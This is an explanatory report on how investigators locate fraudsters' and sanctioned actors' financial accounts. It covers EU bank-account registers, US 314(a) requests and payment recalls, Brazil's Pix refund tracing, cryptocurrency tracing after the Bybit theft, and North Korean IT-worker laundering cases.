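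Colombia has since changed its rules. The Ministerio de Hacienda y Crédito Público's *Decreto 435 de 2026* (2026), issued that April, allows the FIU to give foreign intelligence only to recipients that the sending FIU has authorised. If it wants to share the information with anyone else, even for reasons of national security or human rights, it must explain why and wait for permission. In July 2026 the UIAF listed completing the action plan for access to the secure network among the year's achievements. That completes Colombia's part of the process, but the other FIUs still have to trust it with their information.

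## Central registers of bank accounts in Europe

When FinCEN asks Portugal's FIU about the fraudster, the answer can only be as complete as the Portuguese search. EU law requires each member country to run a central system that shows which institutions hold accounts for a named person, so the search can start there. The system works even if no bank has noticed anything odd about him, and no bank employee has to reply.

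Countries can build such a system in two ways. France copies the details of every account into one database. Germany leaves the details at the banks and queries them automatically.

### France's central file

France's tax authority, DGFiP, runs FICOBA, a national file that lists the accounts at all French banks. The Record's *Attackers breach France's national bank account database* reports that the file contains more than 300 million accounts and covers over 80 million people. France has about 69 million residents, so the file must also include people who live abroad or have died.

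Banks supply the entries, so an account that a bank hasn't yet reported won't appear. An entry shows the account number and the holder's identity and address, and sometimes a tax number, as the member of parliament Charles Sitzenstuhl noted in *Fuite de données personnelles du fichier FICOBA*. A French police officer who looks up the fraudster learns which banks to approach, but still has to get the statements from them. Banks don't have to do anything for the lookup, so most of the delay probably comes from getting permission to search and ruling out people with the same name.

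Many people besides the police can use the file. Dogfinance's *Tout sur le Ficoba le fichier des comptes bancaires* lists tax officials, certain judges, staff of the financial markets regulator, benefit agencies, bailiffs, and notaries settling an estate. It also says entries stay in the file for ten years after an account closes.

People can also ask to see their own entries. The French Assemblée nationale has published advice that victims of identity theft should check FICOBA for fraud committed in their name. Someone with stolen papers can fool a bank, but the victim can see that the account isn't theirs.

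### Germany's automated retrieval

In Germany, police send their request to BaFin, the financial regulator, which queries the banks' data and returns the results. BaFin's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2024*, explains that banks, fund managers and payment firms must store basic details of their accounts and update them daily. An account the fraudster opens on Monday should therefore be findable by Tuesday, whereas a suspicious activity report about it might take months to reach an investigator.

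BaFin holds none of this data itself. Banks must make it available around the clock, according to PASS Consulting's *PASS Account Retrieval Service for banks*, an advertisement for a service that does this for them. The data covers ordinary accounts, custody accounts (which hold securities) and safe-deposit boxes.

Neither the bank nor the customer can tell that a search has taken place. This is an advantage over a 314(a) request, which gives the suspect's name to thousands of institutions. If one of them closes his account in response, he may guess that he is under investigation.

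BaFin made 485,678 retrievals in 2024, 12 percent more than in 2023. Police requested 81 percent of them and public prosecutors 11 percent. In fiscal 2025, American agencies made 314(a) requests about 6,883 subjects, roughly one-seventieth as many, in a country with about four times the population. One retrieval may not correspond exactly to one subject, but that can't explain such a large difference. 314(a) requests are for significant cases where ordinary methods have failed, while German police seem to use retrievals routinely.

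Finding an account and freezing it are separate steps. BaFin's *Electronic Account Retrieval System* says that BaFin may freeze the accounts it finds if they belong to suspected terrorists who live in the EU. Investigators would need another legal power to freeze a fraudster's accounts.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1640 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets out what every national system must contain. Member states have until July 2027 to put it into national law. The systems must cover:

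- payment accounts, and bank accounts that have an IBAN (an international bank account number)
- virtual IBANs, which are extra account numbers that redirect payments to another account
- securities accounts
- crypto-asset accounts
- safe-deposit boxes

Investigators must be able to search by name for the customer, the beneficial owners of a company that holds an account, and anyone who claims authority to act for the customer. Each name must come with a date of birth or similar details, or a unique identification number, which should make it easier to rule out other people with the same name. The entries also show when the account opened and closed, and when each owner or representative started and stopped being one. If the fraudster takes over an existing company and the bank finds out, the entry should show when he became its owner.

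The directive doesn't require the registers to include balances or payments. Closed accounts must remain searchable for five years, and a country can allow up to five more in specific cases.

FIUs must have "immediate and unfiltered" access, which both national designs can provide. Under the directive's preamble, access counts as direct even if another authority holds the data, as long as that authority passes it on quickly and doesn't change or filter it.

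The preamble also says that once an FIU has found an account, it should be able to suspend the account for up to five working days while it analyses the payments and alerts other authorities, or longer in countries where the FIU also recovers criminal assets. It should also be able to ask the bank to monitor the account for a set period instead. Monitoring would help with the fraudster, because the account's future payments may lead to accounts that a search for his name can't find.

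### Searching for the ten accounts

If the fraudster had opened his ten accounts in a country that had fully implemented the directive, a search for his name should find all six accounts in his name, including the payment app account that the 314(a) request missed.

The search also covers declared owners, so it would find any company account where the bank had recorded him as an owner. But he hired directors to keep his name off the forms. If the banks recorded the directors as the owners of his three companies, the search would find none of those companies' accounts. It would also miss his cousin's account, which is under the cousin's name. Completeness would then be 60 percent, even though the register lists all ten accounts.

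A second search may find more. Suppose a bank's report gives investigators the name of the first company's hired director. They look him up and find that he also signs for the second company's account at a different bank. Another report has already led them to the cousin's account, so they now have nine of the ten accounts. With a register, the second search might take an afternoon, while in the United States a 314(a) request about the director could have taken four weeks. The third company has a different director, and nothing in the register connects it to the others, so investigators would have to trace payments to find its account.

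Stolen identities cause a different problem. If investigators know whose identity a fraudster is using, they can search for the victim's name, but the list will mix the fraudster's accounts with the victim's. The opening dates may help to separate them, and the victim can say which accounts are genuine.

Virtual IBANs can hide a customer even when every entry in the register is accurate. Suppose a payment company has one account at a German bank and gives each of its customers a virtual IBAN that routes payments to that account. Under the directive, the register lists these virtual IBANs under the account's holder, the payment company. If one of the customers is a fraudster, a search for him in the German register wouldn't find the number he gives his victims. If the payment company also keeps a payment account for him, that account should appear in the register of the country where the company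 is based.

PwC Legal's *BaFin raises the bar on virtual IBAN compliance* (2026) reports that BaFin is worried about this kind of arrangement, including German virtual IBANs that lead to accounts abroad. A victim or detective who sees a number beginning with "DE" may assume the money is in Germany.

The registers include crypto-asset accounts only if a financial institution in the country holds them for a customer. If the fraudster keeps the passwords to his crypto himself, no institution holds it, so nobody has to report it. An account at an exchange outside the EU won't appear either.

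Registers can also contain mistakes, such as a misspelled name or an account that a bank forgot to report. The directive requires countries to take adequate measures to ensure that their systems show only current information that matches a real account. Checking existing entries will catch wrong information but can't reveal an account that has no entry. To estimate how many accounts are missing, a government could draw a random sample of accounts from the banks' own books and look each one up in the register. This would be much easier than measuring how many of a criminal's accounts have been found, because the banks know which accounts they have.

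Even a perfect register becomes less useful if criminals adapt to it. A fraudster who knows that police can list every account in his name has more reason to use his cousin's. Police will still easily find people who are careless or who had no reason to hide when they opened their accounts.

### Linking the national registers

Today an FIU in one EU country generally has to ask its counterpart in another to search that country's register. The European Commission must link the national systems by 10 July 2029 through the bank account registers interconnection system (BARIS). A French FIU analyst could then look for the fraudster's Portuguese accounts without asking Portugal's FIU and waiting days for a reply. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) will also be able to search the linked systems when it works on joint cases with FIUs.

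Police get access under a separate law. The European Union's *Directive amending Directive (EU) 2019/1153* (2024) lets designated authorities search other countries' registers directly when they investigate serious crime. These authorities must include the offices that trace criminal assets, and can include tax and anti-corruption agencies. The EU needed a second law because the first opened BARIS only to FIUs, supervisors and AMLA, according to eucrim's *New Directive*. A&O Shearman's *Directive on Cross Border Law Enforcement Access* says countries must write this cross-border search into national law by 10 July 2029 as well. The police directive doesn't bind Denmark.

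Direct search would remove one of the main obstacles in the Egmont system, where an FIU has to show a link to a country before asking it for help. An EU analyst won't need to guess that the fraudster banks in Malta before looking there. Police may have less freedom, because a country can restrict its own police to cases where they have justified reasons to believe that another country's register holds something relevant. If a country reads this condition strictly, its police will still need a clue about where the account is before searching.

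The police directive is also meant to speed up the work that follows a search. Banks now send investigators payment records in different formats, and someone has to convert them before analysing them. The Commission will set a standard electronic format, which crypto firms must use too. When a person has accounts at ten banks, this could save more time than a faster register search would.

FinCEN will still have no direct access, so it will have to ask an EU country's FIU about the fraudster. That FIU will be able to check the whole EU. It is less certain that the FIU would do so for an American case when the only known link is to Portugal.

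### The French breach

In late January 2026 an attacker began to search FICOBA with a stolen login, and kept access until 13 February. The login belonged to an official outside the tax authority who could use the file because ministries share information. In its reply to Sitzenstuhl, the government said the attacker had not exploited any flaw in the software.

A government spokesperson told The Record that the breach potentially affected 1.2 million accounts, about 0.4 percent of the file. DGFiP told the public that the attacker had viewed less than 1 percent of the bank details, and that viewing them does not mean anyone has tampered with an account. That is true, but a thief who knows someone's name, address, bank and account number can write a convincing message impersonating the bank.

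If the attacker started around 25 January, 1.2 million accounts comes to about 60,000 a day through one official's login. It's hard to think of an investigation that needs so many. A daily limit on each login would have prevented most of the damage, whether or not anyone noticed the theft. The government said it was working with the national cybersecurity agency to secure outside access. It also mentioned a second login step, introduced in June 2025, as an example of its wider improvements, but that step was for taxpayers using their own online accounts, not for officials searching FICOBA.

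The breach also made the register less useful to investigators. DGFiP cut off outside access as soon as it detected the attack, so officials in other ministries lost direct access to the whole list. It had not restored access by 28 April, more than ten weeks later. By contrast, if one American bank's computers fail, a 314(a) request still reaches the other banks.

Germany's design has no single copy that someone could steal, but it wouldn't necessarily stop an attacker with a stolen login. The French attacker logged in as an authorised user, so someone who took over a German police account could perhaps send requests to BaFin. BaFin handles about 1,900 retrievals per working day, so it probably can't examine each one closely.

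### The case against a list of everyone

A wider objection is that registers cover everyone with a bank account, almost none of whom are suspects. Once a government has such a list, other agencies will want to use it. In France, benefit agencies and bailiffs already use the file, as do detectives.

Germany's experience supports this worry. Besides BaFin's system, the Federal Central Tax Office runs its own account searches. These rose from 915,257 in 2019 to 1.14 million in 2021, according to Basic Tutorials' *Monitoring 1.14 million account retrieval procedures in 2021*. Tax offices started 146,344 of the 2021 searches, and police and domestic intelligence agencies about 1,000, so other users made nearly 87 percent. The German government told parliament that it didn't know what the searches had achieved, largely because no central office evaluated them, which makes so many searches hard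 to justify.

Defenders of registers can point out that banks already have this information, and that a register shows where people bank but not what they earn or buy. The EU has also limited what BARIS will show to the minimum needed to identify who holds or controls an account. Under the police directive, only specially authorised staff can search, they must do so case by case, and the authority that runs the register must log each search. The logs can help catch a dishonest official, but only if someone reads them. If a thief uses a stolen login, the logs mostly help investigators work out afterwards how many people were affected.

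The case-by-case rule protects privacy but makes some crime harder to detect. Police can't scan the whole register for people who have opened accounts at 20 banks in a month, although such a scan might expose some of the money mules criminals recruit. It would also flag many people who were only collecting new-customer bonuses.

A register is arguably more private for suspects than the American system, because the government can search it without sharing their names outside government. The American system gives the names of a few thousand suspects a year, some of whom may be innocent, to many institutions. A register can avoid this, but it exposes the whole population to a smaller risk of misuse or theft. The French breach shows that a single incident can still affect a million accounts.

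### What an American register would change

The United States has no such register. In December 2025, FinCEN told the federal budget office that it had reviewed government and commercial databases and found none that could replace the banks' answers to 314(a) requests. FinCEN was answering a routine question about duplicated paperwork and took no position on whether the country should build a register.

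A register that met the EU's rules would differ from a 314(a) request in several ways:

| | 314(a) request | Register that meets the EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions covered | about 12,800 in 2024, chosen by FinCEN | every financial institution that holds a covered account |
| Closed accounts | past 12 months | past five years |
| Company accounts | banks need not search owners' names | searchable by declared owner |
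| Transactions outside an account | past six months | none |
| Time for the search itself | up to 14 days after posting | immediate for the FIU |

In the earlier examples, investigators had a usable answer 24 days after deciding to search, or 37 days if they had just missed a posting. If the search were immediate, but approval and ruling out strangers still took five days each, they would have the answer in ten days. They could also look up a new name the same day instead of waiting for the next posting.

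The gain in completeness would be smaller. A search for the fraudster's name would find six of his ten accounts instead of five. The register could include the company owners' names that American banks already collect, but it would also contain any false names on the banks' forms. FinCEN would still need 314(a) requests to find money orders and transfers by people without an account.

For each name, one lookup would replace thousands of separate searches. But every institution would have to keep its entries up to date, even if it never had a suspect as a customer.

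Germany's design would be difficult to copy in the United States. BaFin counts 1,292 credit institutions in Germany, while the United States has more than 9,000 banks and credit unions, some of which still check 314(a) lists by hand. Each American institution would need to run a connection day and night or pay a company to run one. A French-style database would be less work for a small bank, which could send in a file of new and closed accounts.

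The database would also be a much bigger target. If FinCEN gave other agencies complete copies, as it has with its existing data, a thief could get in with any one of tens of thousands of logins. Congress could forbid copies, limit how many names each user can look up in a day, and keep the rule that an agency must certify its suspicion before searching. Agencies now have to be selective partly because 314(a) searches are slow and expensive, and a register would remove that restraint.

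## Tracing stolen money from account to account

A payment can connect the fraudster to his third company, which a register can't do because nothing on file links him to the company's hired director. If a victim reports that her money went to one of his companies, investigators can start from the account number without knowing his name. The bank that received the money can see where it went next, which may be another of his accounts.

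Governments run most of these searches to get stolen money back, so their figures measure how much money they stopped, not how many accounts they found.

### Recalling a payment inside the United States

On 1 March four strangers paid $9,000 into the first company's account. Suppose one of them realises that afternoon that it was a scam. She should first call her bank and ask it to recall the payment. She should also ask for a letter of indemnity, in which her bank typically agrees to cover the receiving bank's losses if the recall was a mistake. She should then file a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) that includes the details of the transfer.

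The IC3 has had a Recovery Asset Team for these cases since February 2018. According to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, if a complaint meets the team's criteria, the team sends the details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the account. When the bank answers, the team tells the appropriate FBI field office. Because this is a request and not a court order, the team doesn't have to wait for a judge, but the freeze depends on the bank's cooperation.

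Having the right contact can matter a lot. In August 2025, a group of home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a thief impersonating their lawyers. The buyers reported the fraud to their bank, and the real lawyers tried unsuccessfully to reach the receiving bank. The Recovery Asset Team then asked the receiving bank to freeze the money, and the bank replied that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

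If the money has already moved to another bank, the team can also ask that bank to freeze it. But because the team can't see the payments itself, someone has to tell it about this "second hop" when the recall starts.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) gives results for the whole year. The attempted theft for international cases in this table is the total minus the domestic figure in the FBI's brochure:

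| 2025 | Domestic | International | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3,574 | 326 | 3,900 |
| Attempted theft | $833 million | $331 million | $1,164 million |
| Frozen | $507 million | $172 million | $679 million |
| Share frozen | 61% | 52% | 58% |

The team froze 58 percent of the money, which is a good result, but only in the cases it took on. The IC3 received more than 80,000 complaints about call-centre fraud alone in 2025, but the team started 3,900 recalls for all types of fraud. The average recall involved about $298,000. A victim who loses $2,000, or who reports the loss a month later, shouldn't expect a 58 percent chance of getting the money back, and freezing money is only the first step towards returning it.

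### Money sent abroad

By the evening of 1 March, the $9,000 was in Portugal. The FBI has no contact list for freezing accounts there directly, so it works with its offices abroad, foreign police and FinCEN's Rapid Response Program on foreign transfers.

FinCEN (2026) explains the steps in a fact sheet. The victim or her bank files a complaint with law enforcement, which reviews it and refers the case to FinCEN. FinCEN then contacts the FIU in the country that received the money and encourages it to stop the payment and send it back. The complaint must include:

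- the name and number of both accounts
- both banks, and the countries of the branches that sent and received the money
- the date, currency and amount
- a summary of the fraud

FinCEN also asks banks for any other details they have, such as the thief's fake names, phone identification numbers and cryptocurrency addresses. The program doesn't need these to start a recall, but they may connect the case to others.

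FinCEN has the best chance of stopping a wire transfer if someone reports it to law enforcement within 72 hours. *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019), from ALTA, a trade association for title insurers, lists the FBI's conditions for international recalls at the time. The 72 hours were a strict limit, the transfer had to be at least $50,000, and the bank had to have already sent a recall notice over SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments. FinCEN's current fact sheet doesn't mention a minimum amount, but small cases still seem to be rare. In fiscal 2025 the program received 392 referrals involving $362.6 million, an average of about $925,000 each.

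FinCEN reports that foreign authorities froze $182.2 million of that, or 50 percent, and that $95.5 million went back to victims. By then, victims had recovered about $26 of every $100 they had reported. They may receive more later, because a foreign court or FIU can take a long time to release frozen money. The FBI's international recalls and FinCEN's referrals overlap, so adding the two sets of figures would count some cases twice.

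The program depends on the other country's power to freeze an account, but it is far faster than an ordinary request through the Egmont network. An ordinary request might have brought an interim answer from Portugal by mid-July. If the victim had complained on 1 March, the program might have alerted the Portuguese FIU to the account that same week.

### Why a few days make such a difference

The receiving bank can freeze only what is still in the account. If half of the remaining money leaves each day, a freeze saves 50 percent after one day, 12.5 percent after three days, and less than 1 percent after a week. In practice a thief may move everything at once, and then the bank can save the money only if the recall arrives first.

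Each transfer also gives the investigators more work. They have to find out where the money went, contact another bank and persuade it to act, while the thief only has to make another transfer. If the money crosses a border, the investigators also need help from a foreign authority. If the thief splits it among five accounts, they have to get all five frozen.

Victims often lose the first few days because they don't know anything is wrong. A home buyer who wires a deposit to a false account may find out only when the seller asks where the money is. Bank monitoring can't make up for the lost days if it is slow too. In the earlier example, the first company's bank flagged the payments on 31 March, four weeks after the 72 hours had run out.

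### What a recall finds

Even if the recall recovers all of the $9,000, investigators learn only about the first company's account and the one in Portugal. If both belong to the fraudster, they have found two of his eleven accounts and may still know nothing about the other nine.

A recall can reveal other victims and the next account in the chain without identifying the thief. In March 2025, an elderly home buyer in Missouri received an email that claimed to be from a title company and wired more than $1.3 million to the wrong account. The Recovery Asset Team had the account frozen and learned that other victims had paid into it too. The account's owner was a victim of another scam and had received instructions to send $1 million to an account in Hong Kong. The team then started an international recall.

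The following month, a city government office in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank checked the payment with the bank in Oregon, which recalled it. The single complaint in the Missouri case had exposed an account that thieves were using against several victims, a second account in Hong Kong, and a later theft five times as large. But the person named on the first account was not the thief, and the FBI mentions no other accounts.

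Some thefts reveal many accounts at once. Thieves who take over a victim's bank account may send 50 or more payments at the same time to different accounts at several banks. The victim's bank then has a list of those accounts, which is more than most name searches would find. However, recalling the payments won't show which account holders are accomplices and which are victims, or where each of them sent the money next.

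### How Brazil follows a payment through several accounts

Brazil has built a system that automatically traces stolen money beyond the first account that receives it. Its central bank runs Pix, an instant payment system that handled almost 80 billion payments in 2025. Pix payments arrive within seconds, so a thief can pass money through several accounts before the victim has finished calling the bank.

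Pix has had a refund mechanism for fraud since 2021, but the original version could block and return money only from the first account that received it. It recovered an average of 9.3 percent of the disputed value in 2025, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025). This figure can't be compared directly with the FBI's 58 percent, which is the share of money frozen in cases its team selected. Brazil's figure is the share returned out of all the money that people disputed.

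The new version works like this:

1. The victim disputes the payment, usually with a button in the bank's app, and the victim's bank opens a recovery case.
2. Pix's central directory traces the money from the disputed payment through later accounts. An algorithm picks the payments most likely to be part of the theft.
3. The directory notifies the banks that received those payments. Each bank blocks up to the requested amount and has up to seven days to decide whether its customer took part in the fraud.
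4. The victim's bank then has up to 72 hours to start the refund. The directory asks for money from one account after another until it has recovered the full amount or has no accounts left to try.

In the central bank's example, a victim loses 1,000 reais, and the directory makes five refund requests:

| Request | Blocked in the account | Returned | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First account | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
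| Second account | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Third account | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Fourth account | 50 | 50 | 750 |
| Fifth account | 800 | 750 | 0 |

The old version would have stopped at the first account and recovered nothing.

The main advantage is that banks don't have to trace the money by asking each other. In the American example, bank A had to ask bank B where the first company's $40,000 went, then ask bank C, and either could refuse. If the fraudster ran those companies in Brazil, one victim's complaint could lead to notices about all three of their accounts at once. Investigators would then know about nine of the ten accounts, including the seven they had already found through banks' reports and a 314(a) request. They would find the last one, at the payment app, only if the traced money went through it.

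The central directory can do this because the central bank sees payments between all the banks. Since November 2025, banks have also had to tell the central bank about Pix payments between two of their own customers, which would otherwise leave a gap in the trail. Pix handles only domestic payments, though, so the directory can't trace the money to Portugal.

### Where a Pix trace stops

Investigators can't follow every later payment, because the number of accounts grows too quickly. If each account pays four others, they have 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 accounts to check after three steps, and a fourth step adds 256. Many of these accounts will belong to shops, landlords and others who did nothing wrong.

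The victim's bank can limit the trace by setting a minimum payment size, a maximum number of payments, a maximum number of steps, and a maximum time between money arriving in an account and leaving it. It can also run several traces with different limits and choose for itself which payments to pursue. With looser limits, the trace will find more of the thief's accounts, but more banks will also block innocent customers' money.

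The refund rules protect some of these customers. A bank can reject a notice if it finds no fraud, for instance because its customer sold something to the thief in good faith. The directory can take money from an account only if banks confirm fraud at every step from the original payment to that account. If one bank in the middle rejects its notice, the holders of later accounts don't have to return anything, even if their own banks confirm fraud.

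The directory still records those later customers as fraudsters, so the list of suspicious accounts can be more complete than the refund. Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2026) explains that the bank that confirmed the fraud must reject all the customer's Pix payments except refunds, and that other banks can see the record and use it in their own checks.

Scammers can also abuse the refunds. In September 2026, Diario de Pernambuco's *Como é a nova regra do Pix* reported that people now have 80 days instead of 30 to contest a fraudulent refund. The change is meant to protect merchants from a scam that made them lose money twice.

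The central bank introduced the new mechanism in stages. Banks could start using it on 26 November 2025, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2026), though at first it traced only the original payment. Banks had to use it from 2 February 2026. The central bank confirmed in Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0* (2026) that the mechanism has traced money through several layers of accounts since 11 May 2026.

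It is unclear how much more money this recovers. In March 2026 the central bank was still working out how to measure the mechanism's effectiveness. A recovery rate well above 9.3 percent would be strong evidence that tracing helps, if people are still disputing the same kinds of payments. The central bank could also publish how many accounts each trace finds and how many of the resulting notices banks reject. Those figures would come close to measuring completeness and precision.

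### Following money on a public ledger

Most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a blockchain, a public ledger, which makes this kind of tracing easier. Each entry shows the amount, the time, and the sending and receiving addresses, which work somewhat like account numbers. But nobody has to show identification to create an address, which makes tracing harder.

In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion in ether, a cryptocurrency, from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. Investigators could follow the money from address to address without a subpoena or anyone's permission.

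Investigators sort through thousands of addresses by trying to work out which ones belong to the same person. Suppose one bitcoin address holds 3 coins and another holds 2, and a single transaction spends all 5. That normally requires the secret keys to both addresses, so the same person probably controls them. If a later transaction spends coins from one of those addresses and a third, investigators add the third to the group. This inference can be wrong, because several people can combine their coins in one transaction.

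Investigators next look for a service that knows who its customers are. An exchange often gives each customer a separate deposit address and then moves the deposits into a shared wallet. Investigators who recognise that wallet can tell that the thief's coins reached the exchange, but once the coins are in the shared wallet, only the exchange's own records show whose they are. Investigators have to ask the exchange to freeze the money, and they generally need legal process to get the customer's name, address and identity documents. Even then, the customer may be someone who opened the account for the thief.

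The public ledger shows every transfer but no names. A bank knows its customer's name, or at least the name on the customer's papers, but sees only the payments into and out of its own accounts. An exchange is useful because it has a list of names and also appears on the public ledger.

### What happened to the Bybit money

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published several updates on where the money was. Zhou put the total at $1.4 billion, or around 500,000 ether. "Gone dark" means that investigators had lost the trail:

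| 2025 | Traceable | Gone dark | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | over 77% | 20% | about 3% |
| 20 March | 88.87% | 7.59% | 3.54% |
| 21 April | 68.57% | 27.59% | 3.84% |

The first row comes from cryptonewz's *Bybit CEO Says 77% of Stolen Funds From Record $1.4B Hack* (2025), and that row's frozen share is what remains after subtracting the other two shares. ForkLog reported the figures for 20 March and 21 April.

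Stolen money that has become untraceable can sometimes be traced again later. In March, the untraceable share fell from 20 percent to under 8 percent. Early that month, about 5 percent of the stolen money had passed through a wallet service run by the exchange OKX, and Bybit needed that service's help to trace it. If OKX then supplied the missing information, that would explain part of the fall.

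After that, the thieves used mixers more. These services pool many people's coins so that the ledger no longer shows which withdrawals match which deposits. Between 20 March and 21 April, the amount that could no longer be traced grew by about $280 million, while the amount frozen grew by only about $4 million.

Investigators can therefore trace stolen money without being able to recover it. By 20 March the thieves had changed most of the ether into 12,836 bitcoins and spread them over 9,117 wallets, an average of 1.4 bitcoins each. In a sense the investigators had found more than 9,000 of the thieves' accounts within a month, far more than any of the bank searches would find. But the list had no names, and most of the wallets were not at a company that could freeze them. On 21 April investigators could still follow about $960 million, but they could only watch it.

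Most of the freezing happened early. On 4 March Zhou said that week and the next would be critical for freezing the money. By around then, Bybit had paid $2.18 million in rewards to people who helped. The total had risen to only a little over $2.3 million by June, according to Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security*. Bybit also received 5,012 reports from the public in 30 days, but found only 63 of them valid.

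All of these figures come from Bybit, which lost the money and had reasons to sound optimistic. But it was also in a good position to know, and it reported the jump in untraceable money even though that made the search look worse.

### Freezing stablecoins

A stablecoin is a digital token that a company issues and promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The company can build in a way to block particular addresses, which stops the tokens there from moving. It can do this without the holder's secret key, whatever country the holder is in. Nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether on the ledger itself, because no company issues them.

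The GENIUS Act, a US law from July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze their coins and to obey lawful orders to do so. US exchanges can offer a foreign company's stablecoins only if that company can and does obey such orders too. The Act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. Tether and Circle, the two largest issuers, were already freezing addresses at the request of police before Congress passed it.

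In some respects, this power is much stronger than a bank recall. A bank can freeze only its own customers' accounts, so investigators have to contact another bank whenever the money moves to one. With a stablecoin, they can go back to the same issuer wherever the tokens go. But an order under the Act has to say which tokens or accounts it covers, so investigators must find the address first. The issuer also can't help if the thief exchanges the tokens for something else before the order arrives.

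The issuer may not know who holds its tokens either, because many people get stablecoins from an exchange or another person and never deal with the issuer. FinCEN published a fact sheet in June 2026 on a proposed rule for identifying stablecoin issuers' customers. If the final rule covers only people who buy tokens from the issuer or redeem them with it, the issuer will be able to freeze the fraudster's tokens without having any record of his name.

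### The proposal that FinCEN withdrew

Tracing bank payments depends on what information travels with them. Under current US rules, a bank that sends a transfer of $3,000 or more must record details including the sender's name and address, and pass them to the next institution. In 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end outside the United States. They also proposed stating explicitly that the rules cover cryptocurrency.

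FinCEN withdrew the proposal six years later, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The $3,000 threshold therefore remains. FinCEN had already told businesses that transmit cryptocurrency, in 2019 guidance, that the existing rules apply to them, and withdrawing the proposal doesn't by itself change that.

The lower threshold would have helped most with scams that take a few hundred dollars from each of many people. If 40 victims each sent $500 abroad, banks further along the route would have received the names and addresses of all 40 senders, and investigators could have matched them to complaints more easily. But the rule would also have covered millions of ordinary transfers, such as money migrants send to their families.

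Without the proposal, investigators probably lose little ability to trace payments. A payment can't arrive without the receiving account's number, and the sending bank knows its own customer whatever the amount. The proposal would have attached more names to payments, but mostly the senders' names. To find the fraudster, investigators need to know who controls the receiving account, and a payment could have carried a false name as easily as a true one.

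## North Korean IT workers: one operation behind many identities

North Korea has sent thousands of programmers abroad to take remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names and send the wages home. Many work in Chinese cities near the North Korean border. US sanctions bar American companies and banks from doing business with them, so they collect their pay through accounts in other names. American prosecutors have published unusually detailed evidence of how investigators found some of these accounts.

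### Where one salary went

According to a Justice Department indictment (2025), a worker applied to a California software company in December 2022 under the name of a real American, "Thomas H.", and sent a fake driver's licence and social security card. The group behind him had looked up more than 700 Americans through a background-check service, which let it confirm that stolen details were correct.

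The company hired "Thomas" in January 2023 and sent a laptop to what it thought was his home, but the address belonged to Kejia Wang in New Jersey. Kejia Wang passed the laptop to another helper, Zhenxing Wang, who installed software that let the worker control it from abroad. Investigators call a home full of such computers a laptop farm. It makes the workers seem to be in the United States.

The worker also gave the company account details at a US bank for his salary. Those details were linked to an account that Mengting Liu, who lived in Taiwan, had registered with an online money transfer service. By May 2024 the company had paid in about $199,000. As with a virtual IBAN, the company saw a domestic bank but not the customer behind the account number.

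If investigators had asked every US bank about Thomas H., they would have found only the real man's accounts, and a search for the worker's true name would have found nothing. A search for Liu could have found the account if the money transfer service had received the request, but someone would first have had to connect Liu to the scheme.

### How long the schemes ran

In June 2025 the Justice Department announced what was then its largest set of actions against these schemes. Agents had searched 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states, eight in October 2024 and 21 in June 2025. They also seized 29 financial accounts, 21 websites and about 200 computers. The group that included the two Wangs had used the identities of more than 80 Americans.

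The 29 accounts contained only "tens of thousands of dollars", less than 2 percent of the more than $5 million the Wangs' scheme had earned. But in November 2025, prosecutors announced more than $15 million in civil forfeitures, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Announces Major Enforcement Actions Targeting North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes* (2025).

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm at her Arizona home for a scheme that used 68 stolen identities. When agents searched the house in October 2023, they found more than 90 laptops, with notes matching each one to an employer and an identity. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme that generated* (2025) reports that a judge sentenced Chapman to 102 months in prison in July 2025.

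The cases have continued in 2026. In April a judge sentenced Kejia Wang to 108 months and Zhenxing Wang to 92. In October the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, including two Americans it had arrested, Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena. It also said agents had seized about 187 devices in operations at more than 40 homes in Texas.

| | Chapman | Kejia and Zhenxing Wang | Bostelle and Pena (charged) |
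|---|---|---|---|
| Began | October 2020 | 2021 | 2019 |
| Ended | October 2023 | October 2024 | about July 2025 |
| Employers | 311 | over 100 | over 70 |
| Revenue | over $17 million | over $5 million | about $3 million |
| Known accounts | no total published | 29 seized | no total published |

Chapman's scheme and the Wangs' scheme each ran for about three years or more and ended in the month that agents searched the homes. Investigators probably knew of some accounts earlier, since they needed evidence to get the search warrants, but prosecutors haven't said publicly when investigators found the first one.

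The group didn't need a separate account for each of the 80 stolen identities, because one helper's account could receive several workers' wages. The total number of accounts could be lower than 80 or much higher, so the 29 seized accounts don't show that investigators found about a third of them.

### From one helper to 64 accounts

The best description of how investigators find these accounts comes from an older case, the search for accounts used by Yanbian Silverstar, a front company in China that the US Treasury sanctioned in September 2018. An FBI agent describes the search in the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support an Application for Seizure Warrant* (2022). Silverstar and a related company in Russia employed at least 130 IT workers, according to a later Justice Department indictment.

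In August 2019 the FBI interviewed an American who had let a stranger use their account on a freelance work platform. The American also kept four laptops at home for the stranger, at $100 a month each, and passed on the earnings after taking a cut. The interview led the FBI to the payment account that received the money.

The payment company's records showed that someone had logged in to that account from a dedicated server in Jilin, China, between April 2018 and October 2019. The FBI asked which other accounts had used the server, and the company found 64.

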